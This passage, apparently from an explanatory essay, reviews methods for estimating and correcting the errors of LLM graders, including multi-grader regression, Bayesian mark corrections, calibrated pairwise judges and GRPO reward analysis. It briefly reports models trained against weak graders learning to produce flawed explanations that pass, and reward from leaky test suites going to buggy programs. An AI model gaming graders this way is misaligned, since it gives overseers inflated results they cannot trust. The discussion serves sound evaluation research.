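The paper's example of the smallest Qwen3 model is less convincing. The model's accuracy barely changed with more votes, from 46.3% with one to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But a grader that is right less than half the time gets worse with more independent votes, so independent errors wouldn't have helped here either.

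When people skip explanations, how much it helps to add graders depends on whether they all skip the same ones. If three graders each skip a random 30%, only about 3% of the explanations go unread. If every grader skips the longest 30%, nobody reads those explanations, however many graders there are.

### Estimating many error rates at once

Jain and colleagues got their smallest error from a regression. They wrote the pass-rate equation for every combination of 14 models and 14 graders, then searched for the values that best fit the 196 observed pass rates. The 42 unknowns were each model's share of valid comments and each grader's TPR and TNR. Human labels for some of the models kept the solution close to the truth.

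Without any labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it was about as accurate as the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points.

The average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it seems. Only six models had human labels, so each model was tested with the other five used for calibration, and the average covers just six tests. Five of the six models also had similar results, with 92.8% to 95.4% of their comments valid. Guessing each model's percentage from the average of the other five, without any graders, would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. The regression also assumes that a grader's TPR and TNR are the same for every model, an assumption that failed in biology.

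### Correcting marks on a scale

Many graders give marks instead of a pass or a fail. For these, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose a Bayesian regression, which returns a range of plausible values for each effect it estimates. The simplest version that Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skewed Score* for comparing models is

underlying score = average + grader effect + model effect

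The regression also estimates cut-off points that convert this score into a mark, so the step from 5 to 6 can be larger than the step from 9 to 10. Researchers can add terms for how a grader treats a particular model or question, or for the length of the response. These terms could help when graders skip text. For example, if a grader passes long explanations without reading them, the length term should show that the grader is more generous to them, although a real preference for long answers would produce the same result.

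Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data, so their examples explain the method but don't show how well it works on real grades. The method also needs trusted grades. If all the graders are equally lenient, the regression will include their leniency in the average, as older models of rater leniency did.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tests a simpler Bayesian correction with an offset a and a slope b:

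corrected mark = a + b · original mark

Morandi simulated a strict grader whose marks averaged 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the reference marks from GPT-4 averaged 3.78. With 100 reference marks, the straight-line correction reduced the error in the average from 0.71 points to 0.04. The typical error on a single item fell from 0.74 to 0.36 and stayed there even with 1,500 reference marks. Because the line had a positive slope, it couldn't change the order of the marks, so their correlation with the reference stayed at 0.90. A more flexible correction that used a small neural network reduced the typical error to 0.32 with 1,500 reference marks.

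If the slope is close to zero, the grader's marks hardly depend on quality, and Morandi advises investigating the grader's prompt instead of correcting the marks. The simulated grader was too strict and responded to the quality of every item, so the experiment provides little evidence about grades that are high because nobody read the text.

Another calibration method uses the text of the answers as well as the grade. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) starts with a grader's stated confidence that the first of two answers is better. The method uses a numerical representation of the two answers to find groups of comparisons where this confidence is systematically wrong, such as those in which one answer is much longer. It then corrects many groups at once. Across five datasets, it reduced errors related to the order of the answers by a median of about 64%, those related to length by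 about 60%, and those related to model family by about 46%. It also raised the grader's accuracy by about 4.6 points on average.

The method can improve accuracy because it takes new information from the answers. In effect, it adds a second grader trained on human preferences. It was less effective on the smaller datasets, and it can miss errors whose pattern doesn't appear in the numerical representation. The experiments covered only choices between two answers, so it is unclear how well the method would correct grades for single explanations.

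### Individual grades and training rewards

A correction based only on pass rates can show how many passes are undeserved, but not which ones. Of the 1,000 explanations in the earlier example, the grader who skips 30% passes 755, and 176 of these, about 23%, are flawed. A pass for an unread explanation looks like any other pass, so someone has to read the explanations again to find the flawed ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on items where graders disagree, which would save work but miss flaws that every grader overlooks.

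Correcting the rewards used in training doesn't help either, at least under GRPO, a common training method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Applying Rogan–Gladen to each reward would only subtract one constant and divide by another, and GRPO's rescaling cancels both.

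Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens when a GRPO grader makes errors. Let J be the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. GRPO rescales this difference to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the model still learns to give right answers, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Experiments with a small coding model and artificial errors agreed with this. By this analysis, a grader who skips a random 80% of explanations could still train a model slowly, but one who skips all of them could not.

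That conclusion is probably too optimistic for explanations, because the analysis treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally likely to pass. If some kinds of flawed explanation pass more often than others, a model can learn to produce those, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with tests that accept too many faulty programs but still have a positive J. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow. It drifted down in one of the three families studied and stayed flat in the other two. Even so, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have predicted. A developer who looked only at the averages would have missed those tasks.
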